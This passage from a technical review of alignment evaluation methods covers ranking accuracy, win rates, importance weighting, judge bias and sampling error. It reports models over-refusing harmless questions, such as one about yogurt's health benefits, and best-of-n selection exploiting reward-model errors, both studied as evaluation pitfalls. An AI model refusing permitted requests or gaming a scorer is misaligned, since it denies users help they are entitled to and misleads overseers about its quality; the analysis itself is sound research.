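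Researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between assistant responses. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the model initially ranked wrong by the time validation loss was lowest.

An experiment with Pythia 2.8B compared ranking accuracy with win rate, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses. Both rose early in training. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though test loss was still improving. In a second experiment, the two measures agreed better when the reference model had a stronger influence on the loss. Ranking accuracy is therefore most credible for comparing models that have stayed close to the same reference model.

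Later results also show partial agreement. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) compares its training method with DPO and two DPO variants, SimPO and α-DPO. The table gives ranking accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of subtle preference differences, followed by the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 55.8% / 15.1% | 56.5% / 21.5% | 58.4% / 17.2% | 58.1% / 24.3% |
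| Llama3-8B-Base | 54.6% / 18.2% | 56.9% / 22.0% | 58.2% / 21.7% | 58.6% / 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 53.2% / 26.8% | 54.9% / 32.1% | 55.2% / 34.2% | 55.5% / 34.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% / 40.3% | 55.7% / 44.7% | 55.0% / 46.6% | 56.5% / 46.1% |

DPO has the lowest ranking accuracy and the lowest win rate for every starting model, but the two measures put all the methods in the same order only for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They agree even less when comparing starting models. With DPO, for example, Llama3-8B-Instruct has a slightly lower ranking accuracy than Llama3-8B-Base but more than twice its win rate.

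The choice of pairs can matter more than the choice of method. Mistral-7B-Base trained with DPO ranked 89.8% of pairs correctly when the preferred response had the better style, and 18.7% when it had the worse style. The second figure is far below chance, so the model was mostly following style. A dataset with more pairs of one kind would give a very different accuracy for the same model.

### Probable responses and generated responses

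Even a correct ranking of stored responses may be a poor guide to the text a user receives. Suppose that training lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.20 to 0.02 and the probability of a harmful answer from 0.30 to 0.01. The model now ranks the two correctly, but 97% of its responses are something else, possibly something worse. Other researchers, whom Chen and colleagues cite, have found that DPO can lower the probabilities of both stored responses.

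The ranking can also change with temperature. Ranking accuracy normally uses the policy at temperature 1, and rescaling each token's distribution doesn't always preserve the order of whole responses. For example:

- Response A starts with a token of probability 0.6. Its second token has probability 0.5, and 50 alternatives have 0.01 each.
- Response B starts with the other possible first token, at 0.4. Its second token has probability 0.8, and one alternative has 0.2.

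Scoring fixed text removes sampling noise and length limits, but the experimenter still has to choose a temperature or accept the default, and this can change which response ranks higher. At temperature 1, response A has a probability of 0.30 and response B has 0.32. At temperature 0.5, A has 0.68 and B has 0.29. Greedy decoding would also return A.

### The argument that only win rate will do

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) go further and argue that ranking accuracy is the wrong kind of measure. They consider any evaluation that computes a number from a model, a set of prompts, people's preferences and a comparison model (the anchor), and they require it to have two properties.

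Preference-consistency requires that, with one prompt, one possible response and one anchor response, the score is a strictly increasing function $h$ of the probability that people prefer the model's response to the anchor. Prevalence-consistency requires a mixture's score to be the weighted average of its components' scores. For example, if a model behaves like model 1 on 70% of draws and like model 2 on the rest, its score must be 0.7 times model 1's score plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of anchors.

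They prove that an evaluation has both properties if and only if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the anchor and $P(y\succ y_0\mid x)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y_0$. If $h$ leaves its input unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. The idea is that every distribution is a mixture of single responses. Preference-consistency fixes the score for each single case, and prevalence-consistency then forces the overall score to be the average of those cases, weighted by how often they occur.

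Ranking accuracy fails the mixture condition. Suppose one model gives the preferred and rejected responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.2. Their accuracies on this pair are 1 and 0. An equal mixture gives 0.35 and 0.15, so its accuracy is 1 instead of the required 0.5. More importantly, the dataset determines how much each pair counts, even if the model would rarely write either response.

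The theorem does not specify $h$, and the choice can change which method scores higher. Suppose people prefer model 1's response to the anchor 90% of the time on 70% of draws, and 20% of the time on the rest. They prefer model 2's response to the anchor 70% of the time on every draw. Model 2 has the higher ordinary win rate, 0.70 against 0.69, but if $h$ is the log-odds, model 1 scores higher, 1.12 against 0.85. One reason to use the log-odds is that, under the usual assumption that preferences depend on the difference between two rewards, it ranks models in the same order as average reward.

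Prevalence-consistency is also a strong assumption for safety. One possible rule counts a prompt as safe only if all five sampled responses are safe. Under this rule, a model that is always safe scores 1 and one that is never safe scores 0, but an equal mixture of the two scores 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The theorem excludes this measure, yet an evaluator may have good reason to penalise occasional harm more than in proportion to its frequency. The theorem also applies only to preference data, not to labels that classify a single response as dangerous. When safety and helpfulness preferences are separate, it gives a win rate for each but no rule for combining them.

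The score averages over the responses a model writes, so $\pi$ must include the temperature and any other generation settings for the score to describe what users see. A comparison based on this argument therefore still depends on how text is generated. The argument is best understood as an explanation of what offline scores leave out.

Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss during training can come with a lower win rate, and they recommend choosing between saved versions of a DPO model by win rate. In their experiments with Pythia 2.8B, reinforcement learning, which optimises win rate directly, did much worse than theory predicted. They attribute this to difficulties in optimisation.

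### Reweighting a shared pool

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the average over a model's own responses from text that another model wrote. Let $\pi_0$ now stand for the logging policy, which wrote the pool, and let $J(x_i,y_i)$ be the stored score of response $i$. The estimate for a new policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,J(x_i,y_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

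The ratio $w_i$ is an importance weight. Suppose the logging policy has a true refusal rate of 40% and refused in 4 of 10 logged responses, while the new policy would refuse 80% of the time. Each refusal gets a weight of 2 and each other response a weight of one third. If only refusals count as safe, the estimated safety score is 4 × 2 / 10 = 0.8, which matches the new policy's refusal rate.

The estimate is right on average if the logging policy could have generated every response the new policy might generate. Pools produced by greedy decoding fail this condition, and those produced by top-p sampling usually do too, because reweighting can't account for responses that could never have been in the pool. The probabilities in the denominator must also be computed at the temperature used to generate the pool.

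A common measure of how much information remains after weighting is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one response has nearly all the weight. In the refusal example, the ten responses have an effective sample size of 6.

Long responses are a serious problem because a response's weight is a product over its tokens. If the new policy multiplies the probability of every token in a 200-token response by 1.05, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. In a pool of 1,000 responses where all the other weights are 1, this response would have about 95% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about 1.1.

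Small differences do less damage when they vary in direction. Suppose the log-ratios for the 200 tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the log-weights are roughly normal. The differences then largely cancel, and about 61% of the sample remains effective. At a standard deviation of 0.2, the share falls to 0.03%, or about 3 in 10,000 responses. Alignment training aims to change probabilities in a consistent direction, so the differences may not cancel. A small pool will also usually miss the rare responses with huge weights. If scores are positive, most estimates are then too low, even though the average over all possible pools is correct.

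### Tests of importance weighting

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, tested several ways to limit this problem. In their setting, a policy produces an ordered list of $K$ responses and people rank them. The policy's value is the probability that its first response is also people's favourite. Besides plain reweighting, they tried the following estimators:

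- The direct method trains a reward model on the stored rankings and averages its predictions under the new policy. It needs no weights, but a poor reward model biases it.
- The doubly robust method starts from those predictions and adds a weighted correction for their errors. It is right on average if either the reward model or the weights are correct.
- The set-based method gives one weight to each set of responses, ignoring their order. Seven responses can form 5,040 ordered lists but only one set, so this greatly reduces the variation in the weights.

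The experiment used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses from various language models. Phi-3 was the logging policy, and the evaluated policies were mixtures that moved gradually from Phi-3 to Llama-3. Plain reweighting had the largest errors at every list length. The set-based method did best for lists longer than two, followed by the doubly robust estimators. The direct method worked well for lists of two because the two best responses were usually so close that predicting 50% was nearly right.

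A separate experiment on synthetic data measured how often each estimator ranked two policies in the wrong order, which matters more for comparing methods. A doubly robust version of the set-based estimator was always among the best.

Bhargava and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities to sum to one over the seven stored responses. Their test therefore estimates how well Phi-3 and Llama-3 choose among those seven. A user would see an answer that the model wrote itself, so the results do not show that reweighting works for free text.

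Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied weights to whole responses to retrain a reward model as the policy changed. Because the weights varied so much, in the main language-model experiments they blended the two policies in the denominator and also raised the weights to the power 0.001, which alone turns a weight of 17,000 into 1.01.

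Weights this flat may be enough for retraining. In an ablation with a single training run per version, ordinary reinforcement learning had a win rate of 59.6%. Updating the reference policy in the KL penalty raised it to 67.5%, and the full method with reweighted reward models reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. The weights seem to account for less of the gain than the reference policy update. Flattening is more harmful for evaluation because every method's estimate approaches the pool's average score as the power approaches zero, so the differences between methods disappear.

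### Which methods can be scored

Ranking accuracy and reweighting both work for trained models and rewarded soups. They also work for GenARM, PARM and a sampling version of MOD when the settings are fixed.

Decoders that discard tokens, such as CAGE and value-filtered decoding, assign zero probability to any stored response containing a discarded token. If both responses in a pair have zero probability, the ranking is a meaningless tie. Experimenters should therefore report how many stored responses each decoder could have generated.

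Best-of-n has no simple token probabilities, but it can still reuse a pool if the base model wrote many responses to each prompt at the right temperature. With $N$ independent responses ranked by reward from worst to best and no ties, the response at rank $r$ is the best of a random group of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{r-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Averaging the stored safety and helpfulness scores with these weights gives an unbiased estimate for best-of-n. With 20 responses per prompt and $n=4$, the top-ranked response has a weight of 0.2, and the three lowest have a weight of zero. The weights depend only on rank, so they don't become extremely large for long responses. But the responses must come from the base model that best-of-n uses, so the methods can't all share an arbitrary set of stored responses.

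## Reward models and judges that favour some generation procedures

Best-of-n and reward-guided decoding search for text that a reward model rates highly. If the experimenter then scores the results with the same reward model, or with one that makes similar mistakes, these methods gain points for exploiting the mistakes as well as for producing better text. The choice of scorer can therefore determine which method scores highest, even when every method uses the same prompts, temperature and length limit.

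### How shared errors inflate a score

Suppose the reward model that guides generation and the scorer that evaluates the result each report a response's true quality plus an error. Quality and both errors are normally distributed with variance 1, the errors are unrelated to quality, and the correlation between the two errors is ρ. The scorer then reports that best-of-n improves on an ordinary response by an average of

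$$\frac{c_n(1+\rho)}{\sqrt 2}$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The true gain is $c_n/\sqrt2$, which is 1.25 for n = 16. If the same model guides and scores, ρ is 1 and the reported gain is 2.50. At ρ = 0.5 it is 1.87. A trained model with a true gain of 1.5 that exploits neither model's errors is the better method here, but it loses to best-of-16 whenever ρ exceeds about 0.2.

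Experimenters rarely know ρ, but they know how the two models are related. Using one model for both jobs is the worst case, and it can arise even without search during generation. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, for example, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained nearly all the methods they compared by reinforcement learning on the same reward models that later scored them. Separate reward models trained on the same human choices are a milder case, but they can still learn the same quirks from the data.

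A judge may also come from the same model family as the model it evaluates. Karmakar and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge to score methods that steer a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A preference for Qwen-like text would partly cancel out because every method steers the same model, but it could still raise the scores of methods that change the model's text least. They list using a single judge family as a limitation. Even an unrelated judge can share some errors with a reward model, for instance if both favour long answers.

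### Separating selection from scoring

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, used one reward model to select best-of-n responses and another to score them. Their method, AAD, compares a model's token probabilities before and after DPO training. At each step it considers the tokens whose probability after DPO is at least a tenth of the top token's, and picks the one whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. This factor reflects DPO's implied reward, so AAD, like best-of-n, selects for reward, but it needs no separate reward model.

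On four of the six datasets, Berdoz and colleagues trained the oracle on the full training split and trained the picker and the DPO model on a tenth of it. The oracle ranked 70% to 92% of unseen response pairs correctly, and the picker ranked 62% to 83% correctly. For the other two datasets, Skywork and Nectar, the oracles were public reward models that other teams had trained on the same data.

Using separate models to select and score responses makes selection errors visible. When one model does both, best-of-2 can't have a lower average score than a single sample. When the picker selected the responses, best-of-2 with the smallest Qwen model scored −5.18 on Skywork, below the −3.73 of greedy decoding. Some of that drop may come from sampling itself, since greedy decoding doesn't sample.

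Berdoz and colleagues also let the oracle select the best-of-n output, which favours best-of-n by design. Best-of-50 did not reach AAD's score on Argilla or Nectar, but best-of-4 did on Skywork.

Even with this design, AAD's DPO model and the oracles were trained on the same datasets. Evaluation with GPT-4 provides a check on Skywork and Nectar, where both evaluations used prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The next table gives AAD's win rate over greedy decoding from the same DPO model.

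| Dataset and scorer | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, reward model | 72% | 78% | 66% | 74% |
| Skywork, GPT-4 | 76% | 77% | 73% | 75% |
| Nectar, reward model | 98% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Nectar, GPT-4 | 76% | 76% | 44% | 54% |

On Skywork, the two scorers agree to within 7 points. On Nectar, GPT-4 gives win rates 22 to 40 points lower, and with the smallest model AAD goes from winning clearly to losing slightly. Both oracles share training data with AAD, so shared data alone does not predict how much a scorer inflates the result. To find out, the experimenter has to score the responses again with a different scorer.

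Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, trains a single model to follow a preference vector written in the prompt, and concentrates training on the preferences on which the model currently performs worst. After the main evaluation, they rescored every method's stored responses with reward models that had not been used in training. The text stayed the same, so any change in the methods' ranking must come from the change of reward model.

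MAESTRO kept the best helpfulness–harmlessness front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. The front of Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. RiC learns to reproduce target reward values written in its prompt, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it had fitted its particular reward models instead of the objectives behind them.

The top-ranked method therefore stayed the same when the scorer changed. RiC already had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails under the original scorers (6.60, compared with 10.59 for MAESTRO), so its collapse there did not necessarily change the ranking. Lee and colleagues show the new fronts only as plots, without hypervolumes, so it is hard to tell whether the middle of the ranking changed.

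In their safety experiment, Xu and colleagues scored responses with GPT-4 instead of reward models. They had it compare each method's responses with the base model's on 500 prompts, and calculated separate win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness. By this measure, GenARM's Pareto front was better than that of rewarded soups and about as good as that of multi-objective reinforcement learning.

Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately matters when measuring the trade-off between them. In another experiment, on HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an overall assessment that covered both. Such an assessment partly reflects how the judge weighs a refusal's safety against its lack of help.

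### How refusals shape the curve

How the scorer treats refusals can shift an entire trade-off curve. In a hypothetical example, three models receive the same 100 requests, half of them harmful. The selective model refuses 45 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones.

| Model | Safe, counting refusals as safe | Safe, leaving refusals out | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
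|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 100% | No score | 0% | 100% |
| Always answers | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Selective | 95% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

If refusals count as safe, the model that always refuses gets a perfect score. Excluding refusals prevents this, but then each model's score covers only the requests it answered. The last two columns avoid both problems.

Some reward models rate a refusal above a good answer to a harmless question. Lee and colleagues found that, when preferences were weighted towards harmlessness, models trained on HH-RLHF refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while the new harmlessness model gave them negative scores. As a result, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's HH-RLHF front got worse on both objectives under the new scorers.

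Best-of-n can amplify this kind of flaw. If a model refuses a harmless question 10% of the time, at least one of 16 candidates will be a refusal about 81% of the time. A reward model that prefers refusals would then select one, raising the refusal rate on such questions from 10% to about 81%. If the same reward model scored the results, this increase would count as a gain in safety.

Prompts where refusing is always right can't reveal whether a scorer overvalues refusals. Lee and colleagues nonetheless regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test, on the grounds that its prompts are harmful and refusing is the right response. Not all the prompts are clearly harmful, either. One of their own BeaverTails examples asks which animals a person can hunt for fun, and MAESTRO refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness.

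The two original reward models also disagree strongly with each other. On responses from a model trained for neither objective, they rank only 26% of response pairs in the same order, compared with about 50% for unrelated scorers. Much of this disagreement may be real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the yogurt example suggests that some of it comes from the harmlessness model's tendency to score refusals highly.

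For Swiss-Knife, Karmakar and colleagues left refusals out of the safety score and reported them separately, because a model could otherwise maximise its score by refusing everything. Their safety score is one minus the average of the judge's toxicity and harmfulness ratings. A refusal is usually neither toxic nor harmful, so it still scores very well. MOD had the highest safety score, 0.991, and refused 66.6% of prompts. Its quality score of 0.348 reveals the problem and lowers its harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty to 0.474, the lowest of any method.

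The separate refusal rate also doesn't show which prompts the models refused. The test had 120 prompts, 40 each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Even if MOD refused all 40 harmlessness prompts, it must also have refused about half of the other 80. Swiss-Knife refused 27.5% of prompts, compared with 29.9% for the unmodified model. It may have refused fewer harmless requests, answered more harmful ones, or both.

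Swiss-Knife's safety score was slightly below the unmodified model's (0.964 against 0.975). Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that their selection step sometimes let through mildly harmful text when the correct response was to deflect the request. Separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts would settle the question. Janiak and colleagues published such rates, which showed that PPO's wrongful refusals rose at temperature 1.

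### Length and truncation

Generation settings can also affect scores by changing the length of responses. Suppose two methods write equally good responses, but the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. If one method's generation procedure makes its response the longer one on 80% of prompts, that method wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of comparisons, rather than the 50% it would win if length had no effect.

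A length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if both responses had been equally long. Xu and colleagues reported both this and the raw win rate for GenARM on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter model that had no preference training. On both measures, GenARM closed more than 70% of the gap between the unguided large model and a version trained with DPO, so extra length probably doesn't explain most of its gain. However, a longer answer is sometimes better because of what it adds, so correcting for length can remove part of a real improvement.

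A length limit differs in that it removes text before scoring. Xu and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens in their HH-RLHF comparison, where ARGS beat DPO on 24% of prompts and lost on 71%. On AlpacaEval 2, they observed that ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses got longer. A short limit hides this failure, so the HH-RLHF result may overstate how well ARGS performs.

Lee and colleagues also generated at most 128 tokens, far fewer than the safety experiments with PARM and UniARM allowed. Their prompt describes helpfulness as a thorough response with details, and humour as something brief and casual. A short limit restricts helpfulness more than humour, so it could change the shape of the front between them.

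Truncation can also change whether a response looks safe. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO answers the hunting question with a list of animals, then advises the user to check local laws and get the proper licences. If that advice were cut off, the response would closely resemble the one MAESTRO gives with all the weight on helpfulness. A harmful answer that opens with warnings would instead look safer when cut short.

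Experimenters should therefore report how many responses reach the limit under each method and generation procedure. They can also continue those responses from where they stopped and score them again.

### Checking a scorer against people

Researchers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but a judge with high agreement can still give an inaccurate win rate. Suppose 60% of people prefer method A's response on every prompt. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees perfectly with the majority, but it gives A a win rate of 100% instead of 60%. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge should instead predict what share of people prefer each response.

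Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B to estimate the share of raters who prefer the second response, expressed as a probability $p$. For each training label $y$, equal to 1 if the rater preferred the second response and 0 otherwise, the model received a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, which is highest on average when $p$ equals the true share. Agreement with the majority rose from 77.7% to 87.1%, and the mean squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.126 to 0.076.

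The labels in that test came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a range of personas. On PandaLM, a dataset with human labels, the trained judge agreed with people 73.2% of the time, more often than any judge it was compared with, including GPT-4. Because the two datasets differ, the lower agreement on PandaLM does not directly measure how far Gemini's labels depart from human ones, but a judge that agrees with a model still needs to be checked against people.

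Calibration can also improve without any change in agreement. Rescaling the untrained model's logits left its agreement at 80.7% but reduced its calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.129 to 0.083. The order of two responses also affects a judge's verdict, so experimenters should present each pair in both orders.

For comparisons across generation procedures, the direction of the judge's errors matters as much as their number. Let $w$ be the share of prompts on which people prefer method 1. Suppose the judge agrees with people on a share $a_1$ of those prompts and a share $a_2$ of the rest. Its win rate for method 1 is then

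$$\hat w=w\,a_1+(1-w)(1-a_2)$$

If people prefer best-of-n on half of the prompts and greedy decoding on the other half, a judge that agrees with them on 90% of the prompts where they prefer best-of-n and 70% of those where they prefer greedy decoding has an overall agreement of 80%. But it gives best-of-n a win rate of 60%. A judge with 80% agreement on both sets of prompts would give the correct win rate of 50%.

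Berdoz and colleagues had forty people compare responses from Llama 3B models trained on Skywork. The table compares AAD's win rates in that study with those from the two automatic scorers. EFT is another way of combining the probabilities of the models before and after DPO.

| AAD compared with | Reward model | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before DPO, greedy | 74% | 77% | 71.7% |
| DPO model, greedy | 72% | 76% | 58.7% |
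| DPO model, best-of-2 | 74% | 75% | 73.5% |
| EFT | 68% | 73% | 70.8% |

On average, GPT-4 gives AAD win rates 6.6 percentage points higher than people do. The gap is 17 points against greedy decoding from the DPO model, but no more than about 5 points against the other methods. The reward model shows the same pattern, so both automatic scorers may undervalue greedy decoding from the DPO model. They may also overvalue best-of-2, which ranked third of the five methods on average reward but last in the ratings based on people's choices.

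This evidence is only suggestive. People made 502 judgements in total, and the published ratings imply that some of these compared the baselines with one another. Each row therefore probably rests on about 50 judgements, which gives a standard error of about 7 points.

A fuller check would sample pairs of responses from every generation procedure in the comparison and ask several people to judge helpfulness and safety separately, without telling them which method produced each response. For each objective and procedure, the experimenter would report how often the judge agrees with people and the difference between the win rates they assign. With 200 pairs in each case and 80% agreement, that difference has a standard error of about 3 points, small enough to detect a 10-point bias. Two objectives and four procedures would require 1,600 judgements, not counting repeat ratings.

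Some of the pairs must compare responses from different procedures. A scorer that adds a point to every best-of-n response would still correctly rank best-of-n responses against each other and greedy responses against each other, so agreement within each procedure would look perfect.

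## Sampling error in comparisons of trade-off curves

If an experimenter tested one method twice and called the results A and B, one of them would almost certainly come out ahead. Even when the scorer treats every generation procedure alike, a gap between two trade-off curves may be due to chance. The error has four sources:

- The prompts are only a sample of the requests people might make.
- The responses vary from draw to draw, unless the model decodes greedily.
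- Training with another random seed would have produced a somewhat different model.
- The scorer may change its verdict on a second reading, and another scorer might consistently disagree with it.

Adding prompts or responses reduces the error from sampling them, but not the error from the training run or from a scorer's consistent bias.

### How many prompts and how many responses

Suppose an experimenter draws $m$ prompts and generates $k$ responses to each. Let $\sigma_P^2$ be the variance between prompts in their average score, and $\sigma_G^2$ the typical variance between responses to the same prompt. The variance of the overall mean, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is

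$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac1m\left(\sigma_P^2+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{k}\right)$$

Its square root is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

In Miller's example, scores are yes or no and the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\sigma_P^2=1/12$ and $\sigma_G^2=1/6$. Compared with one response per prompt, two cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

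The next table gives standard errors in percentage points for two invented cases. Both have a total variance of 0.25, of which generation accounts for 0.20 in one case and 0.05 in the other.

| Prompts × responses | Mostly generation noise | Mostly prompt noise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 500 × 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 500 × 16 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 × 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 8,000 × 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

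For a given number of responses, sampling error is smallest when they are spread over as many prompts as possible. But safety benchmarks often have only a few hundred prompts. Generating more responses per prompt is then worthwhile if generation noise is large, but nearly useless if most of the error comes from the choice of prompts.

Treating all the responses as independent hides this limit. In the last column, 500 prompts with 16 responses each would appear to have a standard error of 0.6 instead of 2.0. Averaging the responses to each prompt first, then computing the standard error from those averages, corrects this. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, offers paired comparisons that group repeated responses by prompt.

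Related prompts, such as paraphrases of one request, cause the same problem. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test in which many questions share a passage.

Greedy decoding removes the generation noise, but Miller advises against using it for that purpose. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, a greedy model always succeeds on half the prompts and always fails on the rest. The variance between prompts rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single sampled response. The error is therefore no smaller than with one sampled response per prompt, and generating more responses per prompt can no longer reduce it. Greedy decoding can also change the average score, as in the earlier worked example of a reversal.

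### Comparing methods on the same prompts

When two methods answer the same prompts, the experimenter can subtract their scores prompt by prompt and compute the standard error of the differences. If a prompt is hard for both methods, its difficulty cancels out. With no generation noise, equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two methods' scores, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. (Miller's text gives a reduction of one third for this case, but the paper's own formula gives one half.)

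Pairing cancels only the prompt noise that the two methods share, so generation noise makes up more of the remaining error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that generation noise usually exceeds prompt noise in paired comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from prompts was typically less than half that from generation.

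On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates how large a gap between two typical models has to be for significance at the 5% level:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged responses | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one response | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged responses | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

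Pairing and averaging each help somewhat, but together they make the test several times as sensitive. The gain should be larger for closely related models. In one training experiment on software tasks, where two models started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from the prompts was about a sixth of that from generation. Averaging 36 responses per prompt would cut the total standard error by about three quarters.

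Models made by applying different alignment methods to one base model are similarly related, so sampling several responses per prompt may be worthwhile for them too. However, all of Wang's data came from tests whose questions have correct answers. Two alignment methods may differ most on prompts where safety and helpfulness conflict, which would leave more prompt noise after pairing.

The balance between prompt noise and generation noise also depends on temperature. On a code-reasoning test, Wang found that prompt noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and generation noise was larger at 0.8, while the total was about the same. This agrees with Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may only move the noise from the responses to the prompts.

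An experimenter can measure both parts in a small pilot, but the obvious calculation overstates prompt noise. The prompt averages still contain some generation noise, so the estimate must subtract it:

$$\hat\sigma_P^2=\mathrm{Var}(\text{prompt averages})-\frac{\hat\sigma_G^2}{k}$$

For a paired comparison, both terms refer to the differences between the methods. When Wang estimated prompt noise from five responses to each mathematics problem, leaving out this correction caused an error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

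Wang's rule of thumb for comparisons with one response per prompt is that the paired standard error is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, where $p$ is the success rate and $m$ is the number of prompts. If two methods were each safe on about half of 1,500 prompts, the gap between them would need to exceed roughly 2.5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Nobody seems to have checked the rule on safety scores.

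### Sharing the random draws

Averaging over more responses is one way to reduce generation noise. Another is to give both models the same random numbers. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) call this coupled generation in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. At position $i$ of a response, their sampler draws a random number $U_{i,t}$ from a Gumbel distribution for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and picks

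$$t_i=\arg\max_t\big[\log p_i(t)+U_{i,t}\big]$$

This rule selects each token $t$ with probability $p_i(t)$, so each model's responses have the same distribution as under ordinary sampling. With coupling, both models use the same $U_{i,t}$, so they pick the same token when their probabilities are equal, and usually also when their probabilities differ slightly.

Suppose model A refuses a request with probability 0.6 and model B with probability 0.7, and each has only one other possible response. With independent draws, the variance of the difference between them is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared draws, B refuses whenever A does, and the two differ only 10% of the time. The variance falls to 0.09, so the comparison needs a fifth as many responses. In general,

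$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}}=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{coupled}}+2\,\mathrm{Cov}$$

where Cov is the covariance of the two models' scores under shared draws. Coupling helps if that covariance is positive. It doesn't change the expected difference in average scores.

On multiple-choice questions about computer science, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that coupling Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters gave an equally accurate comparison with 40% fewer samples. The reduction was up to 75% for more similar models and essentially zero for very different ones. Coupling reduced the samples needed by at least 10% for about 61% of Qwen model pairs on school mathematics and about 32% on programming. Only the programming test required long outputs, because the mathematics prompt asked for a single number. Once two responses diverge, the same random numbers act on different text, so the benefit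 may be small for answers of several hundred tokens.

Coupling can change a ranking based on win rates. In one example, three models each give the preferred answer to two prompts with these probabilities:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

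Model 1 ranks last with independent draws and first with shared ones. Corvelo Benz and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that a model's apparent advantage may come from the randomness of generation. But these win rates give no credit for ties, which are more common with shared draws. If a tie counts as half a win, model 1 comes first and model 2 last with both kinds of draws, which matches the three models' average probabilities of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.695. Counting ties this way fully removes the effect of how responses are paired only when each prompt has two possible outcomes. With a wider range of quality, the win rate can still depend on the pairing.

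The effect also appeared with real models on 500 chat prompts, with GPT-4o judging the responses. With independent draws, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it were statistically tied for first place (win rates of 0.386 and 0.383). With shared draws, the original alone ranked first (0.367 against 0.356). For safety and helpfulness scores, the simplest approach is to generate responses with shared draws and compare average scores, because sharing draws does not bias the averages.

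### Coupling different generation procedures

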